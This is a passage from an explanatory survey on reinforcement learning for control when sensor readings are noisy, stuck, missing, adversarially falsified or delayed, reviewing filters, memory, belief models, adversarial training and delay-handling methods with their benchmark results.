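The last test involved a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one, called π0.5, to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two simulated arms. They scored how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not how often the battery went in. The model kept 95% of its normal score under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much as the blur did but barely lowered the score, so the size of an image change did not predict its effect.

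## What can an agent do about noisy, stuck or missing sensor readings?

Changes in friction or mass alter how a machine moves. Sensor faults leave the movement alone and alter only what the policy receives. They come in several forms, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Suppose a sensor measures the distance s from the cart to the wall and reports x:

| Fault | Reading | What can help |
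|---|---|---|
| Random noise | x = s + ε, with a new error ε each time | Averaging, a Kalman filter, memory |
| Bias | x = s + b, with the same offset b each time | Recalibration, a second sensor to compare with |
| Stuck value | x stays at an old value of s | A check for readings that stop changing, memory |
| Dropped value | x is zero or absent | Marking the gap, memory, practice with missing sensors |
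| Falsification | Someone chooses x to do the most harm | Training against an adversary |

Bias is the hardest sensor fault to notice because the readings look steady and plausible. Averaging doesn't remove it, because if every reading is 5 cm too long, the average is also 5 cm too long.

### Averaging removes noise but adds delay

The simplest filter gives the policy the average of the last n sensor readings. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the error of the average has standard deviation σ/√n, so averaging nine readings cuts the noise to a third. But those readings are zero to eight steps old, or four on average, so for a cart moving at constant speed, the filter outputs roughly where the cart was four steps ago.

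Averaging the last nine readings cuts independent noise to a third, but the average lags four steps behind. For a cart moving at 2 m/s with a reading every 0.1 s, this reduces noise of 3 cm to 1 cm but introduces an error of 80 cm, which is more than the 50 cm the cart needs to stop. Reading the sensor every 10 ms would shrink the lag error to 8 cm, but the noise would fall by as much only if errors so close together were still independent, and often they aren't. Halving the noise again takes 36 readings and a lag of 17.5 steps. Averaging therefore suits slowly changing quantities, such as room temperature, much better than fast-changing ones, such as the angle of a balancing pole.

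A *Kalman filter* avoids most of the lag by predicting the movement. *K-Score* (2026) describes it as a classical Bayesian method for estimating a state online, and notes that RL researchers have mainly used it to estimate values, uncertainty or hidden states. For a single quantity, each step works like this:

1. Move the last estimate forward with a model of the machine, and increase its error variance P by q, the uncertainty the model adds.
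2. Compute a weight K = P/(P + r), where r is the variance of the sensor's noise.
3. Correct the estimate: new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction).
4. Reduce the variance to (1 − K)P.

If P is 1 cm² after the prediction and r is 9 cm², the weight is 0.1, so a reading 10 cm from the prediction moves the estimate by 1 cm.

This works as long as the model is right. With the weight on each new reading held at 0.1, if the model's prediction of the cart's movement is off by 1 cm per step, the error in the estimate builds up to 9 cm. An ordinary Kalman filter also does not correct a constant bias in the readings, and a stuck sensor keeps pulling its estimate back to an old position.

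### Rejecting bad readings and filling the gaps

Simple rules can catch the most obvious faults before the readings reach a filter. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) includes a building controller that rejects carbon dioxide readings outside 380–5,000 parts per million, or more than 800 away from the last valid reading. If this leaves no estimate, the controller uses occupancy instead, with a trigger at half of a zone's capacity. But these rules miss a sensor that is stuck at a value within the range, and they can miss slow drift for a long time. A sensor that drifts upwards by 10 parts per million a day would take more than a year to get from 800 to the upper limit.

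The value used to fill a missing reading can matter more than the choice of network. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) randomly removed half of the individual readings from the inputs of models used in fusion research. Filling the gaps with zeros raised the error of an LSTM, a common recurrent network, by 57% and that of a transformer by 85%. When each gap was filled with the last valid reading instead, both models did about as well as with complete data. These models estimate quantities and don't control anything, but the result fits Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' earlier finding that mildly stuck sensors do less harm than dropped ones.

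The gaps in that test were also short. If each reading has an independent 50% chance of going missing, the last valid one is one step old on average. Holding the last value helps much less when a sensor fails for the rest of the run.

### Giving the policy a memory

A policy can learn its own filter if it has a stack of past observations or a recurrent memory. It can then detect that a reading has stopped changing, or that an angle has jumped to zero too quickly to be real. The designer must choose a fixed length for the stack. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) offers a way to gauge that length. It compared state estimates from 2 to 5 stacked observations with estimates from 10 on a simulated walking humanoid. If the estimates hardly differ, the older observations add little.

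Memory can help an agent act when sensor readings are missing. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) tested this with a robot air hockey goalkeeper that lost sight of the puck during blackouts. A policy without memory did well while the puck was visible but got worse as the blackouts grew longer. Policies with memory, trained to imitate a stronger teacher, came close to the teacher's save rate with blackouts of up to 400 ms. With a 400 ms blackout and 5 mm of noise on the puck's position, a policy with a simple linear memory saved 98.5% of shots, and one with a GRU, a standard recurrent network, saved 92.9%. The noise lowered the GRU's save rate by 3.9 percentage points and had no measurable effect on the linear memory's, but the linear memory was not best in every condition.

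*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) found that policies with recurrent memory can assign value to irrelevant parts of the past, which then corrupt later decisions. So a burst of false readings could keep affecting a policy after the sensor has recovered.

A policy with a memory may not learn to use it. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) trained a simulated craft to navigate with failing thrusters that it could not sense directly. At one fault setting, the best policy with memory alone succeeded in 4% of episodes. The paper then gave the true fault to the critic, which is used only during training. With this change, a policy without memory succeeded in 66.4% of episodes, and one with memory in 70.2%. These faults were in thrusters rather than sensors, so the figures don't transfer directly to sensor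 faults, but the technique adds no computation at run time and any simulator can supply the hidden information.

### Learning a belief over the true state

A *belief* is a probability distribution over the present state, given what the agent has observed and done. After action a and a new observation x, the belief b becomes

b′(s′) ∝ O(x | s′) × sum over s of p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum moves the old belief forward through the machine's dynamics, O(x | s′) gives more weight to states that would explain the new reading, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The Kalman filter is a special case in which the belief is a bell curve. When data arrive late, the forward step alone can also bring an old observation up to date.

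The state can include the condition of the sensor. Suppose the angle sensor has a 1% chance of dropping to zero, and the pole was leaning so far a moment ago that a genuine reading of zero has a probability of only 0.1%. After a reading of zero, the probability that the sensor has dropped is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%

This calculation needs the dynamics and the fault rates, which engineers seldom know exactly, so many methods train a network to produce the belief. In *From Pixels to Cooperation Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned world model stores the belief in a recurrent state. Setting one agent's audio input to zero for a random half of the steps lowered the success rate only from 91.4% to 85.2%. *MEMBOT* (2025) first trains a belief network on recorded data, then tunes a policy for each task, so several tasks can share the same belief network.

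Belief networks are hard to compare fairly with plain memory. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) tests them against policies that read stacks of 8 to 160 raw observations. The paper acknowledges that this comparison favours the belief networks, because they receive a fully formed belief at the first step, while the stack starts empty.

### Practising with sensors missing

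An agent that may lose whole sensors can be trained with some of them missing. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* for DIII-D, a fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. The controller reads 114 magnetic sensors that can fail. At the start of each training episode, the simulator switched off each sensor with probability 0.3 and, for the rest of the episode, replaced its readings with its average value. The policy was not told which sensors were missing.

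The test simulated 120 plasma shapes without the 33 sensors, out of 114, that were broken on the real machine. A policy trained on this pattern of failures was off from the target shape by 3.4 cm on average. The policy trained with random failures was off by 4.1 cm, but could in principle cope with other patterns too. The average error was 5.4 cm after training with 10% of sensors missing and 3.9 cm after training with 50% missing, but the 50% policy lost the required plasma configuration on some shapes.

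These differences are less certain than they look because the comparison uses only one training run per failure rate. In a separate experiment, Sorokin and colleagues trained policies with no missing sensors. They report that the full version missed by 4.0 cm on the same broken set, so the masking may have contributed less than the 10% result suggests.

The policy also ran on the real machine, where it kept the plasma safely in the intended configuration. But in one discharge it misplaced a key point of the boundary by 6.9 cm, compared with 2.8 cm in an independent simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the raw magnetic readings had a constant offset, which the conventional software had been calibrated to correct. If they are right, the policy faced a different kind of error from the missing sensors and random noise it was trained on.

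### How much harder does missing data make learning?

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, give a theoretical answer for problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. They assume that each observation arrives complete with probability at least λ₀, independently of the others, and otherwise doesn't arrive at all. The agent knows when an observation is missing but never recovers it.

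They measure *regret*, the total return lost over K episodes of learning compared with the best policy that faces the same gaps. For one algorithm, with high probability,

regret ≤ c × (m × √(H³S²AKι³) + √(H⁴Kι)), where m = 1/(−log(1 − λ₀²)), rounded up

Here c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. Learning a transition requires two observed states in a row, which occur with probability λ₀², and m accounts for the wait for such pairs. It is 1 if 90% of observations arrive, 4 if half do and 100 if a tenth do. Because regret per episode falls in proportion to 1/√K, offsetting a factor of 4 takes 16 times as many episodes, and offsetting a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many.

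The best possible rate with complete observations is √(H³SAK), so the bound for missing data is also worse by √S, or a factor of 10 for 100 states. A second algorithm removes this factor if observations arrive often enough, which means more than 80% of the time for an agent with five actions. The improvement may take many episodes to appear. With 20 states, five actions and 96% of observations arriving, the term without the extra √S dominates the bound only after about 64 million (20⁶) episodes.

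The amount of experience needed does not grow exponentially, even though the number of possible action sequences between two observations does. The amount of computation still can, because the second algorithm plans over up to S × A^H situations, which is about 195 million for S = 20 states, A = 5 actions and H = 10 steps.

Real faults often break these assumptions. Sensors tend to fail for long stretches, one channel at a time, and sometimes because of the state itself, as when sunlight blinds a camera. A stuck sensor keeps returning a value, so nothing marks its readings as missing. The theory also doesn't establish how much missing readings reduce the return of even the best policy. If the machine is perfectly predictable, they might not reduce it at all, because the last observed state and the actions taken since then determine the current state.

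### Training against an adversary that alters readings

Falsified readings need a different model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the *state-adversarial MDP*. An adversary ν replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set B(s). The policy acts on the false state, while the machine continues from the true one. In the experiments, B(s) allows every reading to change by at most ε:

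B(s) = all ŝ in which no reading differs from s by more than ε

The agent wants the highest return under the worst ν. Zhang and colleagues proved that this problem lacks two conveniences of an ordinary MDP. The best policy may have to act randomly, and there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state. They also bounded the damage an adversary can do to a given policy π:

loss ≤ α × the largest D(π(s), π(ŝ)) over all s and all ŝ in B(s)

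D is the total variation distance between the action probabilities for the true and the false reading. At γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no return can exceed 100 times that reward. If rewards are never negative, the bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.5%. The proof uses tools from Constrained Policy Optimization, whose guarantee is loose for the same reason.

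As with CPO, the theory still led to a useful algorithm, SA-PPO, which adds a penalty to PPO whenever a small change in the readings could cause a large change in the action. On a simulated humanoid, the strongest attack cut ordinary PPO's return from 5,271 to 884. One version of SA-PPO scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. PPO trained on attacked observations for half of its steps did badly even with true readings, scoring 174 on the one-legged hopper, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO.

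A policy that responds smoothly to sensor readings can still be unsafe. If a car's planned route runs right along a cliff edge, a small position error puts it in danger however smoothly it steers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). While the agent's policy is held fixed, finding the most harmful false readings is an ordinary MDP, so a second agent, the adversary, can learn to do it with PPO. The adversary is then held fixed while the first agent trains against it, which is a POMDP, so memory helps. RARL alternates in much the same way, but its adversary applies physical pushes.

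The 2021 experiments are useful because they test memory and adversarial training separately and together. The researchers trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell gives its return with true readings, then under the most damaging of many attacks:

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
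| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness penalty) | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

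Memory alone hardly protected the policy, because its training didn't teach it that readings could be wrong. When training included an adversary that falsified readings, memory helped on all four robots. The penalty mattered most on the ant, which has 111 readings to falsify. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), a later paper on the same approach, also found such a penalty important on the ant and much less important on the hopper and walker.

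### Do these gains carry over to ordinary faults?

They carry over only in part. Random noise within the same limit ε does far less harm than an attack, which leaves less to gain. In the 2021 tests it cost ordinary PPO between 7% and 34% of its return, while the worst attack cost it at least 76%. These are the returns under random noise:

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 | 2,710 |
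| Walker | 3,007 | 4,867 |
| Ant | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,486 | 3,619 |

SA-PPO did better on two robots and worse on the other two. On the half-cheetah, it had lost about half of its normal return in exchange for protection that was not needed against random noise. ATLA with memory and the penalty lost much less there, so it may be the better choice under ordinary noise as well. It also had the best results among the online methods on disturbed observations in RobustRLlib's hopper tests. The adversary can also apply a constant bias smaller than ε, so this kind of training should give some protection against such a bias.

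Stuck and dropped sensors can cause much larger errors than the ones tested in these experiments. The adversary changed every reading, but by at most 0.05 to 0.15 on the normalised scale. If one sensor fails and its reading drops to the mean from two standard deviations away, that reading moves 13 to 40 times further than the adversary could have moved it.

Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *Admissable*, make the same objection and use a more realistic adversary, which can remove one sensor for a whole episode. The policy receives a zero in place of the reading and a marker that identifies the missing sensor. Every 5,000 steps, they measure the policy's return without each sensor in turn, then make each sensor's probability of removal inversely proportional to that return. If the return is 1,000 without one sensor and 3,000 without another, they remove the first sensor three times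 as often as the second.

In five runs on each of three simulated robots, policies trained this way earned a higher return without their most important sensor than policies trained with sensors removed at random. The advantage grew with the number of sensors, which ranged from 11 on the hopper to 105 on the ant. On the ant, random removal left a catastrophic weakness to losing one sensor. Averaging the return over every possible missing sensor would hide such a weakness. For example, a policy that earned 3,000 when any one of 104 sensors was missing, but nothing when the last one was, would still average 2,971. The method has so far covered only one missing sensor at a time.

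No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare memory, an explicit estimator and adversarial training on the same control tasks. *MEMBOT* cites 2024 work by Aikins and colleagues in which policies with an LSTM beat classical filtering controllers when observations went missing, but it also notes that few studies focus on sensor dropout. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) has the closest design, comparing three kinds of training under sensor failures: hiding whole channels at random, adding small adversarial errors, and first teaching a network to reconstruct channels corrupted by realistic faults. However, its models estimate one quantity from other sensors, so their errors don't affect later sensor readings as a controller's errors do.

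## How can an agent act well on observations that arrive late?

A late reading can mislead the agent even if it was accurate when the sensor took it, because the machine has moved since. The agent knows which actions it has sent in the meantime, and nearly every method for handling delay starts from that record. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely in simulators, where they set the delays themselves and the agent knew the delay's length or maximum.

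### Why the last observation is not enough

Suppose the cart's controller acts every 0.1 s and its observations are three steps old. The latest one shows the cart 1.1 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s. If the agent has coasted since then, the cart is now 0.5 m from the wall and must brake fully at once. If the agent has braked at 4 m/s² for all three steps, the cart is 0.68 m from the wall, moving at 0.8 m/s, and needs only 8 cm to stop. A policy that sees only the last observation has to choose the same action in both cases.

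Delays harm performance most on fast, unstable machines, as in the earlier benchmark tests. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, trained SAC (Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm) to balance a pole. It scored 964 without delay and 32 with a five-step delay that it did nothing to correct for. Delays can matter less in slower tasks. In Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, a simulated robot arm that used only the latest available image closed a drawer in almost every episode, even with delays of about 20 steps, but slid a plate to its goal in only 5% of episodes with the same delays.

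A policy without memory can at least learn from data that pairs each state with the action carried out in it. The standard SARSA algorithm credits a reward to the last observed state and the newest action, although the machine was carrying out an older action in that state. The dSARSA variant credits the older action instead. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (Liotet, Maran and colleagues, 2022) notes that dSARSA performs well for such a simple method. However, its policy still can't distinguish the coasting cart from the braking one.

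### The augmented state

The standard remedy is to give the policy the last observed state together with all actions sent since then. For a delay of Δ steps, this *augmented state* is

xₜ = (sₜ₋Δ, aₜ₋Δ, aₜ₋Δ₊₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The two carts now look different. One appears as (1.1 m, 2 m/s, 0, 0, 0) and the other as (1.1 m, 2 m/s, −4, −4, −4).

The augmented state xₜ has the Markov property, meaning that earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of xₜ₊₁. The probabilities for the next state to arrive, sₜ₋Δ₊₁, depend only on sₜ₋Δ and aₜ₋Δ, the first two entries of xₜ. The remaining actions move up one place and the newest action joins the end. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht proved in 2003 that the best policy for this enlarged MDP is also the best policy for the delayed problem, so any ordinary RL algorithm can search for it.

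Even the best delayed policy may get less reward than an undelayed one, because the agent can remain uncertain about the present state. It forms a belief over the possible present states by repeating the forward step of the belief update once for each action in the augmented state. If the dynamics are perfectly predictable, the belief is a single point, and delay does not reduce the reward once the first observation has arrived. The tests below mostly use MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard robots are deterministic apart from their starting positions. Real machines are less predictable, so those tests probably understate the harm from long delays.

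A recurrent policy doesn't need the explicit list of actions if it receives its own previous action as an input at every step. But Alves Neto points out that training on long sequences takes more memory and computation and makes it harder to trace rewards to the actions that produced them.

### Late observations and late actions

Constant observation and action delays of the same length pose the same decision problem. If observations arrive three steps late, the agent chooses the action for time t knowing the state at t − 3 and the three actions taken since. If actions take effect three steps late, the agent knows the present state and the three actions already queued, and chooses the action that will follow them. In both cases the augmented state contains the last known state and the three actions after it, so the same policy is best.

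Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, include the time the policy takes to compute:

total delay = observation delay + computation delay + execution delay

The right decision depends only on the total delay. For example, an agent with two steps of observation delay, one of computation and three of execution needs the same policy as one with six steps of observation delay.

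The rewards are matched to actions differently. Under an action delay, the machine produces the reward r(sₜ, aₜ₋Δ) at time t. The agent can see the state, but the reward belongs to a command it sent Δ steps ago. Under an observation delay, the reward is r(sₜ, aₜ), which belongs to the newest action but depends on a state the agent hasn't seen yet. The enlarged MDP therefore uses the expected reward under the belief:

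R_Δ(xₜ, aₜ) = average of r(s, aₜ) over the belief given xₜ

A reward that arrives before its state can also reveal part of that state. The reward for a walking robot, for example, usually depends on its forward speed, so the agent could infer something about the speed before the delayed observation arrives. For this reason, Liotet and colleagues, like Lee, Kim and Han, assume that each reward arrives together with its state.

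### What the augmented state costs

With 100 states, 4 actions and a five-step delay, there are 100 × 4⁵ = 102,400 augmented states. A ten-step delay gives about 105 million. *Variational Delayed Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) cites a bound for one standard algorithm in which the experience needed grows in proportion to the number of augmented states. By that bound, a five-step delay would multiply the experience needed by 1,024.

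An agent with a neural network doesn't have to visit every combination of observation and past actions, because the network receives the actions as extra inputs and can generalise between combinations. A walker with 18 observations and 6 actions needs 18 + 9 × 6 = 72 inputs at a nine-step delay. The hard level of the combined benchmark by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delays both observations and actions by nine steps, so the total delay is 18 steps and the walker needs 18 + 18 × 6 = 126 inputs.

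Learning suffers even though these inputs are small by modern standards. In tests by Lee, Kim and Han, SAC with the augmented state scored 2,231 on the one-legged hopper at a five-step delay, close to its undelayed score of 2,435. At a 20-step delay it scored 299, although the input had grown only from 26 numbers to 71. The difficulty therefore probably comes more from working out what a long queue of actions does to the machine than from the size of the input.

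When observations are delayed, the policy has to act before it sees the current state. During training, though, every state arrives eventually, and the learner can then look up which state the machine was in at each decision. Most methods that avoid the growth of the augmented state use this information.

### Predicting the present state

One approach is to predict the present state and give the prediction to an ordinary policy, so the policy's input stays the same size however long the delay is. The predictor is usually a learned one-step model. It predicts the next state from the last observed state and the first queued action, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the following state, and so on until it reaches the present.

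Each prediction inherits the error of the one before. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) bounds the total. If the model's error in a single step is at most ε, and two nearby states can move apart by a factor of at most L per step, then after Δ steps the error is at most

ε × (L^Δ − 1) / (L − 1)

With ε = 1 cm and L = 1.1, the error bound is 11 cm after 8 steps, 2 m after 32 and about 20 km after 128, which is too large to be informative. The bound grows exponentially only if L is greater than 1. With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 cm. Step-by-step prediction therefore suits machines that settle on their own, such as a cooling system, better than a balancing robot.

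The paper's alternative is the Directly Forecasting Belief Transformer (DFBT). It takes in the last observed state and the queued actions, and outputs all the missing states at once, so no prediction depends on another. It trains on recordings of undelayed runs, where the true states are known. SAC then learns a policy on the predicted states. Its critic also uses them to estimate returns several steps ahead, which speeds up learning.

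On three simulated MuJoCo robots with observations delayed by 128 steps, this combination scored between 0.20 and 0.41, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and SAC without delay scores 1. Three earlier predictors scored between 0.02 and 0.15. For the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, 128 steps is 6.4 seconds, and acting on information that old is plausible only because the simulator is so predictable. When rare random disturbances were added, the combination scored between 0.13 and 0.35.

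Part of DFBT's advantage may come from the rewards. Its input includes the reward from every step of the delay, even steps whose states have not arrived yet, so the rewards can leak information about those states. Other researchers prevent this by delaying the rewards as well. Deployed machines often don't measure a reward, so the predictor would need retraining without it, and its accuracy without rewards is unknown.

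The method also depends on good recorded data. At a 32-step delay, it scored 0.42 to 0.68 with a predictor trained on recorded data, but only 0.09 to 0.11 when the predictor learned from scratch alongside the policy. Fine-tuning a trained predictor during RL raised the score from 0.68 to 0.84 on the hopper and from 0.64 to 0.96 on the walker, but slightly lowered it on the half-cheetah.

### Imitating a policy trained without delay

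Liotet and colleagues skip the prediction and train the delayed policy to copy an expert that sees the present. Their method is called DIDA (Delayed Imitation with Dataset Aggregation):

1. Train an expert in a simulator without delay.
2. Run the expert, and store each true state and action.
3. For each moment, build the augmented state that a delayed agent would have had, and label it with the action the expert chose from the true state.
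4. Train the delayed policy, or student, to predict the label from the augmented state.
5. Let the student control the simulator, label the new situations with the expert's choices, add them to the data and train again.

Step 5 matters because a student trained only on the expert's runs has no training data from the situations its own mistakes lead to. The simulator must have no delay, or at least allow querying the expert on the true state.

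Liotet and colleagues prove that a perfect student's expected loss of return, compared with its expert, is at most

2Δ × L_T × L_Q × L_π / (1 − γ)

Here L_T limits how far the machine moves in one step, L_π limits how sharply the expert's action changes with the state, and L_Q limits how sharply the return changes with the action. The bound grows only linearly with the delay and is smaller for smoother experts. A smoother expert may achieve a lower return, however, so the engineer has to balance the smaller bound against that loss.

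Imitation can fail when the present state is uncertain, because the expert never had to deal with uncertainty. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s and is equally likely to be 0.5 m or 0.7 m from the wall. The expert would brake at 4 m/s² in the first case and coast in the second. A student trained to minimise its squared error brakes at 2 m/s², which is too little at 0.5 m. A student that reproduces the expert's probabilities coasts half the time. The sensible choice is to brake at the full 4 m/s², but the training examples never show the expert braking because it is unsure where the cart is.

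With a five-step delay, DIDA learned faster than the other methods on four simulated MuJoCo robots. On a simulated pendulum, only SAC with the augmented state learned faster. DIDA nearly reached its final score within 250,000 steps on the pendulum and 500,000 on the robots, counting the steps used to train its expert. It still did much worse than its expert on the half-cheetah. Liotet and colleagues suspect this is because the simulator carries out random actions at the start of the episode, until the first delayed observation is ready. These actions could leave the half-cheetah on its head before the policy gets control.

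Another test of DIDA used historical exchange rates. The agent traded euros against dollars every minute, and each trade took effect 10 seconds late, a delay of one sixth of a step. It made a profit on 2019 prices after paying the difference between buying and selling prices, but the test did not include trading fees.

### Learning through shorter delays or a reference policy

A learner can also train on an auxiliary task with a shorter delay and use its value estimates to improve the policy for the long delay, as ADRL (2024) does. In the example with 100 states and 4 actions, a two-step auxiliary task has 1,600 augmented states instead of 102,400. The same recorded run can supply examples for both tasks, since the learner can process the states as if they had arrived sooner.

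BPQL (Belief Projection-Based Q-Learning, 2023) takes this to its limit with a critic that has no delay at all. The policy still acts on the augmented state, but the critic evaluates each action in the true state, which the learner knows by the time it trains. The critic's input therefore doesn't grow with the delay. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* compares these methods on the scale where undelayed SAC scores 1:

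| Robot | Delay (steps) | SAC with augmented state | ADRL | BPQL | DFBT with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 8 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Half-cheetah | 32 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Half-cheetah | 128 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Hopper | 8 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Hopper | 32 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hopper | 128 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Walker | 8 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
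| Walker | 32 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Walker | 128 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

When observations arrive eight steps late, ADRL and BPQL recover most of the lost return on the hopper and walker, and neither needs the recordings that DFBT was trained on. Both largely fail when the delay reaches 128 steps.

Wu and colleagues arrive at a form of imitation from a different starting point. Their method, VDPO (Variational Delayed Policy Optimization), treats control as a problem of inference: which policy makes a successful run most probable? That probability is hard to maximise directly for a delayed policy π_Δ, so they introduce an undelayed reference policy π and maximise a lower bound:

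log P(success under π_Δ) ≥ average of log P(success) over runs of π − KL(runs of π, runs of π_Δ)

VDPO alternates between improving the two terms of its objective. The first improves when the reference policy gets better at the task, which ordinary RL without delay can achieve, and the second improves when the delayed policy behaves more like the reference policy. The two policies therefore learn together. The delayed policy is a transformer that also learns to predict the present state.

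Wu and colleagues report that VDPO performed similarly to the best earlier approach with about half as many samples. Their theory only partly explains this, because their bound on the samples needed for imitation depends on the number of augmented states and so still grows exponentially with the delay. The bound also shrinks as the permitted probability of failure shrinks, which looks like an error, since greater certainty should require more data.

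VDPO, DIDA, BPQL and ADRL-based SAC provably converge to the same policy, which averages the undelayed policy's actions over the belief. They therefore differ mainly in how fast they learn. All four also fail to teach the agent to be more careful when it is unsure where the machine is.

### Merging augmented states that lead to the same place

Many different augmented states can lead to the same present state. On a grid without walls, "left, then right" and "right, then left" end on the same square, so a policy doesn't need to tell them apart. Lee, Kim and Han merge augmented states that give the same belief over the present state, which they call *belief-equivalent*.

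With deterministic dynamics, each augmented state leads to one definite present state, so merging leaves at most one group per ordinary state. The 102,400 augmented states shrink to at most 100 groups. Lee, Kim and Han prove that the best policy for the merged problem is also the best for the delayed one, and that the bound on the experience needed no longer depends on the delay. With random dynamics, two beliefs are seldom exactly equal, so the method can instead merge beliefs that are nearly equal. This loses some return, and Lee, Kim and Han also bound the loss.

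Finding equivalent states directly is impractical for robots whose states and actions are continuous. The practical algorithm, D²HPG (deep delayed homomorphic policy gradient), relies on the fact that for a deterministic machine the merged problem is simply the original problem without delay. It works as follows:

1. Collect experience under delay and store it.
2. Once the late states have arrived, line them up with the actions and rewards that belong to them.
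3. Train an undelayed policy and critic on the realigned data.
4. Train the delayed policy with BPQL, and also pull the average and spread of its actions towards those of the undelayed policy.

In practice this is close to imitation combined with BPQL. Unlike DIDA, it doesn't need an undelayed simulator, because it reconstructs the undelayed experience afterwards.

The table gives returns at a delay of 20 steps, averaged over all of training and five seeds. "Step-by-step prediction" is a version of SAC with a learned one-step model.

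| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without delay | 3,279 | 8,608 | 2,435 | 3,306 | 3,228 | 964 |
| SAC that ignores the delay | −84 | −262 | 28 | 55 | 363 | 24 |
| Step-by-step prediction | 818 | 553 | 596 | 103 | 407 | 68 |
| SAC with augmented state | 697 | 111 | 299 | 347 | 341 | 341 |
| VDPO | 2,420 | 2,342 | 1,360 | 795 | 791 | 19 |
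| BPQL | 2,070 | 2,861 | 1,527 | 847 | 1,198 | 568 |
| D²HPG | 2,694 | 4,089 | 1,819 | 1,152 | 1,830 | 637 |

D²HPG led on all six tasks, by 11% to 53% over the next best method, but this lead depends on the long delay. With a delay of five steps, D²HPG and BPQL scored almost the same on several tasks, and VDPO beat both on the ant and the walker. The figures are averages over training, so they reflect how fast each method learned as well as how good its final policy was.

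The best method kept only 35% of the undelayed return on the walker and 48% on the half-cheetah. A perfect delayed policy should lose almost no return in a deterministic simulator, so most of this gap comes from a failure to learn and could in principle be closed.

Lee, Kim and Han also added random errors to the actions at a ten-step delay, to test D²HPG when its assumption of deterministic dynamics fails. With errors of 10% of the largest possible action, D²HPG kept 65% to 84% of its normal score, and BPQL kept 69% to 89%. D²HPG did better than BPQL on two of the five robots and worse on three. Merging therefore gives no clear protection against randomness, but assuming deterministic dynamics doesn't seem to make a policy much more fragile than BPQL's.

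### Random delays

On a real network, one message may take one step to arrive and the next may take five, so states can arrive in the wrong order, several at a time or not at all in a given step. A varying delay can do more harm than a constant one, even if it is never longer. In *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays*, BPQL scored 0.87 on the hopper task with a constant delay of eight steps, but 0.20 when the delay varied between one and eight.

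Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) keep the problem manageable with an *ordering assumption*: the agent may use a state only after it has received and used all earlier ones. Suppose the states from times 1, 2 and 3 arrive at times 3, 5 and 4, respectively. At time 4 the agent has the state from time 3, but must keep using the one from time 1 because the state from time 2 hasn't arrived. The length of its action queue therefore changes irregularly, which methods built for constant delays aren't designed for.

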